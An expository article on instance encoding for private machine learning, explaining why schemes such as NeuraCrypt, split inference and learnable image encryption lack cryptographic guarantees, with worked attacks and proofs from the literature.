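# Instance encoding for private inference and training, and why it lacks the guarantees of cryptography

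## What is instance encoding, and what does encryption promise instead?

Instance encoding is a family of machine learning techniques that transform each private input, such as a medical image or a photograph, before its owner gives it to someone the owner does not trust. The recipient works only with the transformed version, either to train a model on many of them or to make a prediction from one. The transforming function is called the encoder, and its output is the encoding. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea and required that a model trained on encodings be about as accurate as one trained on the originals, and that the encodings make it hard to learn anything sensitive about those originals. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, because an encoder can preserve accuracy by returning its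 input unchanged or protect privacy by always returning the same constant.

Cryptographic methods can also compute on hidden data, but they make large networks much slower. Much of the appeal of instance encoding is that it avoids this slowdown, since any ordinary training program can run on the encodings without modification.

### A hospital and a phone

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that wants to release mammograms with cancer labels so that outsiders can build classifiers from them. (The experiments used chest X-rays.) The hospital generates a neural network with random weights and keeps the weights secret. It runs every image through the network and publishes the resulting encodings with the diagnoses. Anyone can then train a classifier to predict a diagnosis from an encoding. The classifier doesn't work on raw images, so its developer needs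 the hospital to encode each new patient's scan, because only the hospital has the weights.

An example for prediction is a phone that labels the landmarks in its owner's photographs. A small model on the phone picks out the part of a picture that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar images get similar lists. The full index of landmarks may be too big for the phone. *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) gives its size as 1.2 gigabytes for five million entries and 120 gigabytes for five hundred million. So the phone sends its embedding to a server, which compares it with the embeddings of known places and returns a label such as "Chapel Bridge". Sending the embedding unencrypted is instance encoding. Rishi and Mughees, presenting for Apple, reject this version with a slide headed "Embeddings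 Leak Original Data", and the feature Apple ships encrypts the embedding first.

Many other proposals do send the bare numbers. In split inference, an engineer splits a trained network into a client part $f_c$ and a server part $f_s$. The device computes $h = f_c(x)$ from its input $x$ and sends $h$ to the server, which computes the output $y = f_s(h)$. *DRAG* (2025) calls this arrangement private to a certain degree, and then attacks it. The attacker is usually the server itself. *Position Matters* (2026) assumes an honest-but-curious server, which runs its half of the network correctly but tries to reconstruct the input from what it received.

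The idea goes by several names. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, list four:

- Learnable encryption covers schemes like the hospital's, which scramble data in a way that a network can still learn from.
- Split inference is the cut network just described.
- Split learning makes the same cut during training, with the server sending gradients back to the client. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) traces split inference to it.
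- In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different facts about the same people (a bank their payments, a shop their purchases), and each sends encodings of its own columns to a joint model.

*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) adds data obfuscation to the list. "Learnable encryption" is an unfortunate name, because such schemes do not meet cryptographers' standard for a cipher.

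A keyed encoder takes a secret key as a second input. The owner generates the key once and reuses it for every item. The key could be the order of a shuffle or the hospital's random weights. An unkeyed encoder has no secret key, so anyone who has the code can run it. Either kind may also use fresh randomness for each input, such as noise. Split inference is normally unkeyed, since whoever runs the server has often built the client's half of the network too.

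### What an attacker tries to do

Cryptographers define privacy through a game that an attacker should lose, and Carlini and colleagues did the same for instance encoding. In their distinguishing game, the attacker names two inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, that have the same label. A referee picks one by tossing a fair coin and returns its encoding, and the attacker guesses which input was encoded. Blind guessing wins half the time, so an attacker who wins with probability $p$ has an advantage of $p - 1/2$, which is at most 1/2. The inputs must share a label because the scheme is meant to reveal the label. The hospital prints it next to the encoding, so reading it is not a breach.

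A re-identification attack starts from a list of candidates. *NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the public challenges for NeuraCrypt, in which the attacker receives a set of original images and their encodings in scrambled order, and is scored on the number of correct matches. If the scheme is secure, the attacker can do no better than matching at random, which gets one pair right on average, however long the list is.

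In a reconstruction attack, the attacker sees an encoding and, without a list of candidates, has to produce a copy within some small distance of the original. For images, the usual distance is mean squared error per pixel, which is convenient but only loosely related to what a viewer would recognise. Reconstruction can also have honest uses. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) considers a camera that sends only features to a server, and treats reconstructing a viewable picture from them as a service or an attack depending on who does it.

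An attacker who can reconstruct an image closely enough can also pick it out of a list, and one who can match encodings to a list can tell two inputs apart. The reverse isn't true, since an encoder that reveals only the average brightness of an X-ray lets an attacker tell a light scan from a dark one but not reconstruct either. Distinguishing is therefore the hardest attack to prevent and reconstruction the easiest, with re-identification in between. Carlini and colleagues call protection against reconstruction arguably the weakest form of privacy that anyone could expect. Maeng and colleagues point out that even a large reconstruction error need not stop an attacker from inferring some property of the input, which for a scan might be the patient's sex.

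### What an attacker may know

An attacker who knows the encoder can encode a guess $x'$, compare the result with the encoding $e$ they hold, and keep adjusting the guess until $\|e - \mathrm{Enc}(x')\|^2$ is as small as possible. Maeng and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the encoder except its fresh randomness, because a defence should not depend on keeping the design secret.

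The prior is what the attacker knows about inputs in general before seeing any encoding. Chest X-rays look rather alike, and an attacker who ignores the encoding and always guesses the average chest X-ray achieves a mean squared error equal to the variance of the data. A blurry but recognisable reconstruction of a chest is therefore little evidence by itself that the encoding leaked information. A fair test measures how much the attacker learned from the encoding beyond the prior.

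An attacker trying to break a keyed scheme benefits most from having a set of originals with their encodings, because these let the attacker work back towards the key. Cryptographers rank attackers by this kind of access. Lecture slides from UT Austin start with an attacker who has only ciphertexts, then consider one who also knows some of the matching plaintexts (a known-plaintext attack), and then one who can obtain the ciphertext of any plaintext they choose.

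In their 2021 paper, Carlini and colleagues remark that anyone could get such a pair by visiting the hospital, having a scan taken and looking at their own data. The visitor would still have to find out which published encoding is theirs. NeuraCrypt's creators replied that an attacker might well get a few originals this way, but that nobody who already held all of them would bother to attack. Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers deliberately design for implausible attackers, since attacks that need a lot of help at first tend to need less later. That seems the better rule for medical data, because nobody can recall a published dataset, and a break ten years later would still expose the patients in it.

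### What encryption promises

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, objected to ciphers that are merely hard to invert. A function can be hard to invert in general but easy to invert on the special messages people actually send, and even a function that nobody can invert may reveal every second bit of the message. They compared such ciphers to a handkerchief over the face, which does not fool the wearer's mother and still lets a stranger see height and hair colour.

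They asked for more. Take any yes-or-no question that is easy to answer from the message itself, and suppose that always guessing the likelier answer is right with probability $p$. An attacker who sees the ciphertext should not be able to do noticeably better than $p$. Cryptographers call this semantic security, and today they usually state it as a game. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, gives the version for chosen-plaintext attacks, which runs like this:

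1. The challenger draws a secret key $k$. A hidden bit $b$, 0 or 1, stays fixed throughout.
2. The attacker sends two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$.
3. The challenger encrypts $m_b$ under $k$ and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as they like, with new messages or old ones.
5. The attacker outputs a guess $b'$.

With a single round this is the basic game for semantic security. The repetition is what brings in chosen plaintexts: by sending the same message as both $m_0$ and $m_1$, the attacker gets an encryption of a message they know. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker, the difference

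$$\left|\Pr[b'=1 \mid b=0] - \Pr[b'=1 \mid b=1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the key length. For a fair hidden bit this is twice the size of $p - 1/2$, the measure used for encodings above, so a perfect attacker scores 1 here and 1/2 there.

An attacker can win this game against any cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. In an example from UNC Greensboro course notes, a user sends either "Yes" or "No". The attacker asks for an encryption of "Yes" and checks whether it matches what the user sent. Secure ciphers therefore add randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts, all of which the key holder can decrypt.

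This promise covers labels too, so a program without the key can't predict diagnoses from ciphertexts better than chance. If it could, an attacker could send a healthy scan and a diseased one as the two messages, run the program on the reply, and win more often than the definition allows. Instance encoding, however, requires such predictions to be possible. Yala and colleagues therefore call semantic security overkill for their purpose, since the hospital publishes the diagnoses anyway and wants to hide only the rest of the image. That goal is coherent, but Carlini and colleagues proved that useful encoders face severe limits even there.

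Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without the key, and the result is encrypted too. In Apple's landmark search, the server computes similarity scores from the encrypted embedding, and the phone decrypts them. The keys exist only on the device, according to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*.

Secure multiparty computation is a protocol in which several parties exchange messages to compute a joint function of their private inputs and learn nothing but its output. *Secure Multiparty Computation* (Lindell, 2021) describes such a protocol as secure if no attacker can do more harm than in an imaginary world where everyone hands their input to an incorruptible third party, who returns only the outputs.

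### Leakage during the computation and through its result

Even a perfect protocol doesn't limit what its output reveals. In Lindell's example, two people securely compute the average of their salaries. If one earns 50,000 and the average is 60,000, that person can work out that the other earns 70,000. Carlini and colleagues call protection during the computation physical privacy, and protection against what the result reveals functional privacy. A trained model is also a result, so it can reveal its training data however carefully the parties computed it. Differential privacy limits this leakage by bounding how much any one record can change the result.

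Instance encoding blurs this division because the encoding is a single message that the recipient keeps. Suppose two hospitals encode their datasets and send them to an aggregator that trains a joint model. A dishonest aggregator can invent a dataset, encode it, train another model on that encoding and the first hospital's, and repeat this with other invented datasets. Multiparty computation prevents this, but Carlini and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with only one message per party can do so for a nontrivial task, unless a trusted party runs the learning. The remaining option is to measure how much each encoding leaks by itself. If that amount is small, nothing that anyone later computes from the encoding, including a trained model, can leak more.

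### Four pixels and a secret shuffle

A very small keyed scheme can illustrate the attacks. Each image has four pixels with values from 0 to 9, and its label records whether the values add up to more than 20. The owner picks one of the 24 possible pixel orders at random as the secret key and rearranges every image with it. For example, the key might move pixel 1 to position 3, pixel 2 to position 1, pixel 3 to position 4 and pixel 4 to position 2.

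The attacker submits (0,0,0,0) and (9,0,0,0), which have the same label. The all-zero image comes out as (0,0,0,0) under every key, while the other comes out as a 9 and three zeros, here (0,0,9,0). The attacker wins every time without knowing anything about the key, for the maximum advantage of 1/2. A bigger key doesn't help. The pixels of a 1,000-pixel image can be shuffled into more than $10^{2500}$ possible orders, but an all-black image comes out all black under every one. Re-identification is nearly as easy, because shuffling doesn't change the pixel values. The attacker sorts the pixels of each encoding and of each candidate, and looks for matches.

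The shuffle does hide something. Given only (0,0,9,0), an attacker who knows neither the key nor anything about typical images cannot say which of the four pixels was bright, and a guess is right one time in four. Known pairs put an end to that, and two can be enough:

| Original | Encoding |
|---|---|
| (9,9,0,0) | (9,0,9,0) |
| (9,0,9,0) | (0,0,9,9) |

Position 1 holds a 9 in the first encoding and a 0 in the second. Only pixel 2 has those values in the originals, so pixel 2 moves to position 1. Position 3 holds a 9 in both encodings, which matches pixel 1. Position 4 must hold pixel 3, and position 2 must hold pixel 4. The attacker now has the key and can unshuffle a new encoding such as (0,7,2,5) into (2,0,5,7). A single known image with four different pixel values would also have revealed the key.

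Suppose the owner instead uses a proper cipher on the same images, adding a secret random digit to each pixel, keeping only the last digit of the sum, and drawing new random digits for every image. Each image, (0,0,0,0) or (9,0,0,0), is then equally likely to become any of the 10,000 possible encodings, so the attacker's advantage is exactly zero. A known pair reveals only digits that the owner will not use again. But without the secret digits the encodings are pure noise, so nobody can train a classifier on them.

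## Can an encoding be useful and still make inputs indistinguishable?

The shuffled four-pixel images were useful, but an attacker could easily tell them apart. Enciphering the images made them impossible to tell apart but also useless. A better encoder might strike a compromise, but Carlini and colleagues proved limits on this in a 2020 paper. If an encoder supports many different prediction tasks, an attacker can use the encodings to tell typical inputs apart. If it supports only one task, it still leaks information unless that task is almost perfectly solvable. Even without these limits, no encoder could meet the standard of multiparty computation, because it sends only one message.

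### Why one message is not enough

Halevi, Lindell and Pinkas, who proved in 2011 that the dishonest aggregator's trick with invented datasets is unavoidable when each party makes contact only once, describe the leak with a "residual function". Suppose several parties want to compute $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with the help of a server. Once the first $i$ parties have sent their messages and left, their inputs are fixed, and what remains is a function of the other inputs alone:

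$$g_i(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n) = f(x_1, \dots, x_i, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

If the server and the remaining parties collude, they can evaluate $g_i$ on as many made-up inputs as they like.

Suppose five people take a majority vote, and two of the first four voted yes. In an ordinary secure protocol, a fifth voter who votes no learns that the motion failed, and so that at most two of the others voted yes. With the server's help, the fifth voter can compute the result for both a yes and a no. The motion passes with a yes and fails with a no, so the fifth voter learns that the others split two to two. How much this matters depends on the function. For a sum, computing extra results reveals nothing more, because the last party can always subtract their own number from the result.

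In the two-hospital example, the aggregator could even use an empty second dataset and get a model trained only on the first hospital's patients, which that hospital never agreed to release. A protocol with several rounds prevents this, because the first hospital must take part in every run. In *Non Interactive MPC, (Quantumly) Revisited*, Ananth, Bhardwaj and Gupte (2026) call the leak an inherent barrier for classical protocols without interaction, and seek a way around it using quantum information.

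### Any useful dataset encoder leaks a little

Theorem 3 in the paper, the most general of the three theorems, covers almost any way of turning a training set into something the owner can publish. The encoder may blend examples together, add noise, or even train a model on the whole dataset and publish that model as the "encoding". The distinguishing game changes slightly. The attacker now chooses a labelling rule and two datasets of $n$ examples that are identical except for one example, which is replaced by another with the same label. The referee encodes one of the datasets, and the attacker guesses which.

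The theorem requires very little usefulness. A model trained on the encoded data must reach 51% accuracy on ordinary, unencoded inputs, both for some labelling rule $c_1$ and for its opposite, $1 - c_1$. (The formal statement puts 0.51 where the definition counts errors, but the proof uses 51% accuracy.) Training may fall short of this with probability $\delta$. There must also be another rule, $c_2$, that differs from both, and each rule must split the inputs evenly between the two labels. Some attacker then has an advantage of at least

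$$\frac{0.99 - 2\delta}{3n},$$

and the attack takes hardly longer than training one model.

The proof starts from a task that is easy but that the game does not allow. Let $c_1$ pick out the scans of patients with pneumonia and $c_2$ the scans of women. Given an encoded dataset, an attacker can learn whether a label of 1 means "sick" or "healthy" by training a model on the dataset and checking its predictions on fresh scans. The proof uses 1,000 fresh scans, which is too few to detect 51% accuracy as reliably as the proof requires. About 17,000 would be enough, and the result still holds because the attacker can draw as many as they like.

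This doesn't win the game yet, because the two datasets have opposite labels. The proof therefore puts two more datasets between them:

| Dataset | Scans with label 1 | Scans with label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All sick patients | All healthy patients |
| A | Sick women | Healthy men |
| B | Healthy women | Sick men |
| End | All healthy patients | All sick patients |

Each dataset shares a rule with the next. Label 1 means "sick" in both Start and A, "woman" in both A and B, and "healthy" in both B and End. The attacker's test separates Start from End with a gap of $0.99 - 2\delta$, so it must separate at least one neighbouring pair with at least a third of that gap. The attacker can turn one dataset of this pair into the other by replacing one example at a time with another that has the same label. At least one of these $n$ replacements accounts for $1/n$ or more of that pair's gap.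 The datasets just before and after that replacement differ in one example, whose label is unchanged, as the game requires.

For 5,000 scans, and training that never fails, the bound is $0.99/15{,}000$, or about 0.000066. The paper defines advantage as $p - 1/2$, but the proof bounds the difference between how often the attacker gives a particular answer when it is right and how often when it is wrong, which is twice $p - 1/2$. The proof therefore guarantees only that the attacker wins with probability at least 0.500033. At that rate, an observer would need nearly a billion rounds to distinguish the attacker from someone tossing a coin.

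This still fails by the standard of cryptography, because the attacker's advantage isn't negligible. The user of a secure cipher can reduce that advantage by choosing a longer key, but here the advantage has a lower bound that depends on the size of the dataset, and no setting of the encoder can reduce it further.

Differential privacy allows a much larger gap than Theorem 3 requires. Under its parameter $\varepsilon$, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. That allows a gap of up to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ between two datasets that differ in one record. For $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 0.46, about 7,000 times the gap that Theorem 3 requires for 5,000 scans. So the theorem does not rule out training with differential privacy. It could not, because a hospital can train a model that way and publish it as the encoding of its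 whole dataset.

The attack requires more than one possible rule, because if the rule were known in advance, the encoding could just describe it and contain nothing about the patients. On a conference poster, Carlini and colleagues summarized the result by saying that an encoding scheme isn't "strongly private" if people can use it to learn two distinct functions.

### Many tasks make a fingerprint

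The hospital in the earlier example wants outsiders to build classifiers from its encodings, perhaps for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Theorem 4 shows that an attacker can exploit this flexibility with only one encoded scan, not a whole dataset.

The theorem is about encoded accuracy, which means that a classifier trained on encodings must be able to predict a new input's label from its encoding with an error rate of at most $\eta$ (the paper writes $\epsilon$). There must also be many different things to predict. For $m$ yes-or-no questions about an input $x$, let $F(x)$ be the string of correct answers. Carlini and colleagues call a set of tasks $(m, \gamma)$-rich if, for every fixed string of answers, $F(x)$ differs from it on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions for at least 99% of random inputs $x$. Independent questions with evenly split answers are ideal. For a random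 input, $F(x)$ then differs from each fixed string on about half of the questions, and $\gamma$ can be as close to one half as desired if $m$ is large enough. With 100 such questions, $\gamma$ is 0.38.

The attack works like this:

1. For each question, the attacker collects example inputs, labels them with the correct answers, encodes them and trains a classifier.
2. The attacker draws two random inputs, $x_0$ and $x_1$, that have the same label under the rule for the game, and works out $F(x_0)$.
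3. The referee returns an encoding $e$ of one of them. The attacker runs all $m$ classifiers on it and writes down their answers, $G(e)$.
4. If $G(e)$ disagrees with $F(x_0)$ on less than a fraction $\gamma$ of the questions, the attacker guesses $x_0$. Otherwise they guess $x_1$.

If $e$ came from $x_0$, the classifiers are wrong on a fraction $\eta$ of the questions on average. A nonnegative quantity whose average is $\eta$ can reach $\gamma$ with probability at most $\eta/\gamma$ (Markov's inequality), so the attacker wrongly guesses $x_1$ at most that often. If $e$ came from $x_1$, then $x_0$ is just another random input, and richness makes the two strings differ enough in 99% of cases. The attacker thus says "$x_1$" with probability at least 0.99 when it is correct and at most $\eta/\gamma$ when it isn't. The difference is at least

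$$0.99 - \frac{\eta}{\gamma}.$$

The paper states this as a bound on $p - 1/2$, which can't be the intended scale because $p - 1/2$ never exceeds 0.5 and the bound can approach 0.99. The proof, like that of Theorem 3, subtracts one probability from another, which gives $2p - 1$. The following figures are for 100 independent questions.

| Encoded accuracy | Gap ($2p-1$) | Advantage ($p-1/2$) | Attacker wins at least |
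|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.43 | 93% of the time |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.36 | 86% |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 73% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 60% |

Below an accuracy of about 62%, the bound falls to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Markov's inequality gives a conservative bound because it allows for all the classifiers failing on the same encodings. This does happen with some encoders, such as one that sends the original image 60% of the time and pure noise otherwise. Classifiers reach 80% accuracy on its output, and the best possible attacker has a gap of 0.6 because it always wins on the originals and can only guess on the noise. With very many questions, the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.59, so a general proof could hardly guarantee more.

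If the classifiers' mistakes are independent instead, the attack is far stronger than the table suggests. At 90% accuracy, the answers inferred from an encoding differ from the correct answers for the original scan on about 10 questions out of 100, and from those for another person's scan on about 50. The chance that any of 10,000 other people's scans differs on 25 or fewer is roughly 0.3%, so the attacker could re-identify a patient in a long list of candidates.

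Mixing inputs weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. If an encoder mixes two random inputs, a classifier predicting the label of one may be nearly always right when both have the same label but can only guess when the labels differ. Its accuracy on encoded inputs is then about 75%, and with 100 questions the attacker still wins two times in three. The same paper reconstructed images encoded by InstaHide, which mixes private inputs in pairs like this.

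The two inputs are random apart from having the same label, so the attack isn't an unlikely worst case that depends on finding a convenient pair. The richness assumption is more of a restriction. A hundred diagnoses don't satisfy it if each disease affects only 5% of patients, because answering "no" to all of them is then about 95% correct for a typical patient. That limits $\gamma$ to around 0.05, which is also the error rate of a useless classifier that always answers "no". But the questions needn't be medical. The attacker could ask whether the left half of a scan is brighter than the right, provided that a classifier can learn the answer from encodings. An encoder meant for unknown future tasks probably preserves many such features.

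The attacker also has to encode their own examples to train the classifiers, which anyone can do with an unkeyed encoder. If the encoder also uses no fresh randomness, the attacker can skip the classifiers, encode both inputs and compare the results. A secret key makes it harder for the attacker to encode examples, but the 2020 definitions don't account for one. In their paper on NeuraCrypt, Carlini and colleagues point out that the attacks also work on keyed encoders if the attacker can request encodings. In *Syfer*, Yala, Quach and colleagues (2022) assume the attacker can't, and acknowledge that this threat model is weaker than the one for encryption.

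### A single task

An owner could give up this flexibility and build a separate encoder for each task. A classifier trained on encodings for one task would then be little help with encodings for another, and the attacker could not collect a fingerprint. At the extreme, the encoder could output only the correct label. Its encodings would be perfectly accurate, and also perfectly private, because the game only uses two inputs with the same label. But the hospital would already need a perfect diagnostic program to encode a new patient's scan this way, so it would have no reason to ask outsiders for one.

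Theorem 5 shows that something similar is true of every private encoder. Suppose a classifier reads encodings with a 10% error rate among the sick and among the healthy, and suppose the encodings of all sick patients look alike, as do those of all healthy patients. The classifier must then be wrong on 10% of the possible encodings of each scan, with only the encoder's fresh randomness determining when it errs. Anyone who can run the encoder can therefore encode the same scan many times, classify every copy and take a majority vote, which will almost never be wrong.

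A perfectly private encoder would therefore turn a mediocre classifier into a nearly perfect one. If no nearly perfect classifier can be built for the task, the encoder can't be perfectly private. In practice, some scans are harder to classify than others, and an encoder that lets a classifier do well on the easy ones also lets an attacker tell easy scans from hard ones.

The formal version has a tolerance $\tau$, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Either the voting classifier has an accuracy of at least $1 - \tau$, or an efficient attacker achieves a gap of at least

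$$\frac{1}{2} - \eta - \tau.$$

The vote uses $20\ln(1/\tau)/\tau^2$ encodings of each input, about 24,000 for $\tau = 0.05$. If the vote is wrong too often, some patients must have encodings that the classifier gets right hardly more than half the time. The attacker looks for one of these patients and a second patient who has the same diagnosis and whose encodings the classifier gets right at least $1 - \eta - \tau/2$ of the time. This takes at most $8/\tau^2$ random pairs on average, or 3,200 for the same $\tau$. The attacker submits the two scans, runs the classifier on the encoding that comes back, and guesses the second patient if the diagnosis is correct. This result is less damning than Theorem 4 because the attacker has to search for a suitable pair.

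Suppose nobody can diagnose a disease from a scan with more than 95% accuracy, and a classifier reaches 90% on the encodings. Taking $\tau$ as 0.05, the gap is at least 0.35, again on the scale of $2p - 1$, so the attacker wins at least about 67% of the time. The gap could be zero only if accuracy on the encodings were 55% or less, barely better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues round this figure to "around 50%".

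### Why homomorphic encryption escapes

Homomorphic encryption lets a server train on ciphertexts for any number of tasks, yet no efficient attacker can tell two ciphertexts apart, so it might look like a counterexample.

The theorems don't apply to homomorphic encryption because all three attacks require running a trained classifier and reading its predictions. A server that trains on homomorphic ciphertexts gets an encrypted classifier whose predictions are also encrypted. An attacker following Theorem 4 would get 100 encrypted answers about the mystery input, and comparing them with $F(x_0)$ under encryption would only produce another ciphertext. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical work on watermarks and adversarial attacks, relies on the same distinction in one of its proofs. A program that sees only ciphertexts can learn an accurate classifier "only under the encryption",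 and does not learn where the boundary between the two classes lies.

This protection suits the phone that looks up landmarks, because the person who wants the answer also holds the key. It suits the hospital much less. Outside researchers could train on its encrypted scans, but they couldn't check whether their classifier worked, or use it on anyone, without sending the results back to the hospital for decryption. Instance encoding avoids this inconvenience by making the predictions readable to everyone, but that also makes the attacks possible.

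Homomorphic encryption doesn't solve the one-message problem for a group of hospitals either, as Halevi and colleagues note. Someone has to be able to decrypt the joint model. If that party colludes with the server, the two can also decrypt any other model the server trains from the same ciphertexts.

### What the theorems leave open

Even an encoder that fails the distinguishing game almost completely may prevent reconstruction. Suppose an encoder outputs only the answers to 100 independent yes-or-no questions about a scan. Those 100 bits are far too few to specify an image of many thousands of pixels, unless the attacker's prior knowledge supplies nearly all of it. Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems don't rule out protection against reconstruction. Proving anything about reconstruction requires a definition of a close copy, which depends on the kind of data.

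Much of the later theory starts from this gap. Hwang and colleagues take the 2020 result as a reason to aim only for encodings that nobody can invert. They also conclude that any strong differential privacy guarantee is incompatible with useful instance encoding. That is a fair reading of Theorems 4 and 5 for the encoding of a single input, but it doesn't extend to differentially private training on a whole dataset. Maeng and colleagues also consider differential privacy unsuitable for instance encoding, because it is meant to make even the two most different inputs indistinguishable.

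Encoders built for one known task are the other possibility. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) proposes an encoder that a customer trains for a particular prediction and keeps on its own trusted systems. The untrusted cloud sees only the encodings and the model that processes them. Theorem 4 doesn't apply, since the encoder needn't support any other task. Outsiders also can't run the encoder to prepare an attack. Theorem 5 still applies if the task is hard, but the leak it describes may be minor. For example, an encoder that outputs a single risk score would let an attacker tell a clear case from a doubtful one but reveal little else about the patient.

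An encoding with dozens or hundreds of numbers could reveal much more, and Theorem 5 gives no upper limit. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* argues that its encodings are non-invertible, assuming a continuous encoder whose output has far fewer dimensions than its input. Those assumptions guarantee that some different inputs share an encoding, so no attacker can recover every input exactly, but an attacker with a good prior could still produce a close copy.

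## How much does scrambling pixels with a secret key hide?

The four-pixel shuffle is a simple version of a real family of keyed encoders that their designers call learnable image encryption. In *Learnable Image Encryption*, Tanaka (2018) wanted the owner of surveillance footage to be able to give it to a developer, who would train a network on it without seeing the people in it. The images were to be encrypted "only for human not for machine". This is a modest goal, because an attacker can also use a computer to analyze the encrypted images.

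### Shuffling inside blocks

Tanaka's encoder cuts a colour image into blocks of 4×4 pixels. It splits each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, into two numbers between 0 and 15, so that 57 becomes 3 and 9 (3 × 16 + 9). Each block then holds 96 numbers. The key determines which of these the encoder reverses, replacing $v$ with $15 - v$, and how it shuffles them. The encoder applies the same reversals and the same shuffle to every block of every image. It then combines the numbers in pairs to form colour values again, and the result looks like coloured noise.

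Tanaka used 4×4 filters that move four pixels at a time, so each position covers exactly one block, whereas the first filters in an ordinary network straddle the edges of blocks. Leaving aside the split into small numbers, such a filter computes a weighted sum of the block's values. If the key shuffles the values, reordering the weights to match gives the same sum. If the key reverses a value, changing the sign of its weight and adding a constant also preserves the sum. Training can find suitable weights without anyone revealing the key. The split makes this harder because the two halves of an encoded value may come from different pixels, but a few extra layers that process each block separately can help.

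Accuracy fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, Tanaka's network reached 86.3%, compared with 88.4% on the original images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 56.8%, compared with 59.1%. With a conventional image cipher, accuracy dropped to 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 20.9% on CIFAR-100.

### Flipping each pixel where it stands

Developers often enlarge a training set by shifting and mirroring its images. If a server does this to Tanaka's encodings, the blocks no longer line up with the filters. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks with Pixel-based Image Encryption Considering Data Augmentation* (Sirichotedumrong, Maekawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 56.4%, compared with 85.8% when the owner made the extra images before encoding them.

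Their own encoder leaves every pixel in its place. For each of a pixel's three colour values, a secret bit determines whether the encoder replaces $v$ with $255 - v$, as in a photographic negative. A second part of the key then determines which of six orders the three values are put in. The key therefore selects one of $2^3 \times 6 = 48$ transformations for each pixel. The classifier's first layers process one pixel at a time and learn to adjust for these transformations. Later layers can then detect shapes as usual because the pixels haven't moved. Accuracy was 86.2% when the server shifted and mirrored the encodings, compared with 93.0% on the original images.

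### One key for every image

Both encoders can use a single key for a whole dataset, which lets an attacker who can have a few images encoded recover all the others. *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (Chang and Case, 2020) demonstrates this. For the pixel-wise scheme, the attacker submits one image in which every pixel has the same three colour values $a$, $b$ and $c$, chosen so that none is the negative of another. From the encoding, the attacker learns which values the encoder flipped at each pixel and where it put each colour. The attacker can then reverse these steps on any other image encoded with the same key and recover the original exactly.

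Chang and Case attacked a version of Tanaka's scheme that doesn't split each value in two. They submitted small helper images, each with one marked pixel, and tracked where that pixel's values ended up. A single 4×4 helper image with 48 well-chosen values is enough for this version. Splitting the values adds little protection, because two chosen blocks are then enough. Those blocks give each of the 96 positions a pair of numbers from 0 to 15, and $16^2/2 = 128$ such pairs remain distinct even after a reversal.

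Someone attacking a surveillance system may be able to find the key without submitting anything, because a photograph of the empty corridor that the camera watches closely approximates an original. With the key, they can undo the scrambling completely. *Beyond Classification* (2026) points out that keyed block transformations preserve the information in an image, whereas blurring removes information even if everyone knows the settings.

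Tanaka had already conceded part of this. Chang and Case quote an admission that scrambled images are "not exactly encrypted".

### A fresh key for every image

The obvious remedy is to draw a new key for each image. This doesn't work for Tanaka's classifier, which relies on every block having the same arrangement. Chang and Case cite experiments by the pixel-wise scheme's designers in which Tanaka's classifier had very low accuracy with fresh keys. The pixel-wise scheme does much better. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2020), in *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks*, rate its classification performance "high" whether the key is reused or changed for each image. The owner also doesn't need to store fresh keys, since nobody needs to decrypt the images.

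They also seemed secure. Sirichotedumrong, Kinoshita and Kiya (2019), in *On the Security of Pixel-Based Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to turn encodings back into originals, using 5,000 images of 96×96 pixels. It recovered visible content when all images shared a key and failed when each had its own, which they took as proof of robustness. But their network processed each pixel separately, so it had little chance of recovering images with different keys. An encoded 57 could equally well have been 57 or 198 before the flip, and only the surrounding pixels can show which is more plausible.

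A few months later, Chang and Case attacked the scheme without training or known originals, relying on the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Their simpler attack flips every value above 127 by subtracting it from 255. If the encoder turned an original pair such as 57 and 60 into 198 and 60, the attack restores 57 and 60. It gets bright areas wrong, and would turn a pure black-and-white drawing entirely black, but in ordinary photographs the outlines of objects reappear.

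The more advanced attack decodes each pixel by comparing it with a neighbour that has already been decoded. It tries all 48 treatments and keeps the one whose colours differ least from the neighbour's. Suppose the neighbour is (200, 120, 60) and the encoded pixel is (118, 192, 57). Flipping the last two values gives 63 and 198, and reordering the three values gives (198, 118, 63), which differs from the neighbour by 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The next best of the 48 differs by 13. The first pixel has no decoded neighbour, so the attacker can produce 48 versions of the whole picture and choose the most sensible one by eye. The method makes mistakes at sharp edges and can carry them into later pixels, but Chang and Case sometimes recovered clearer objects than with the simpler attack, and some of the original colouring.

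### Why the number of keys didn't help

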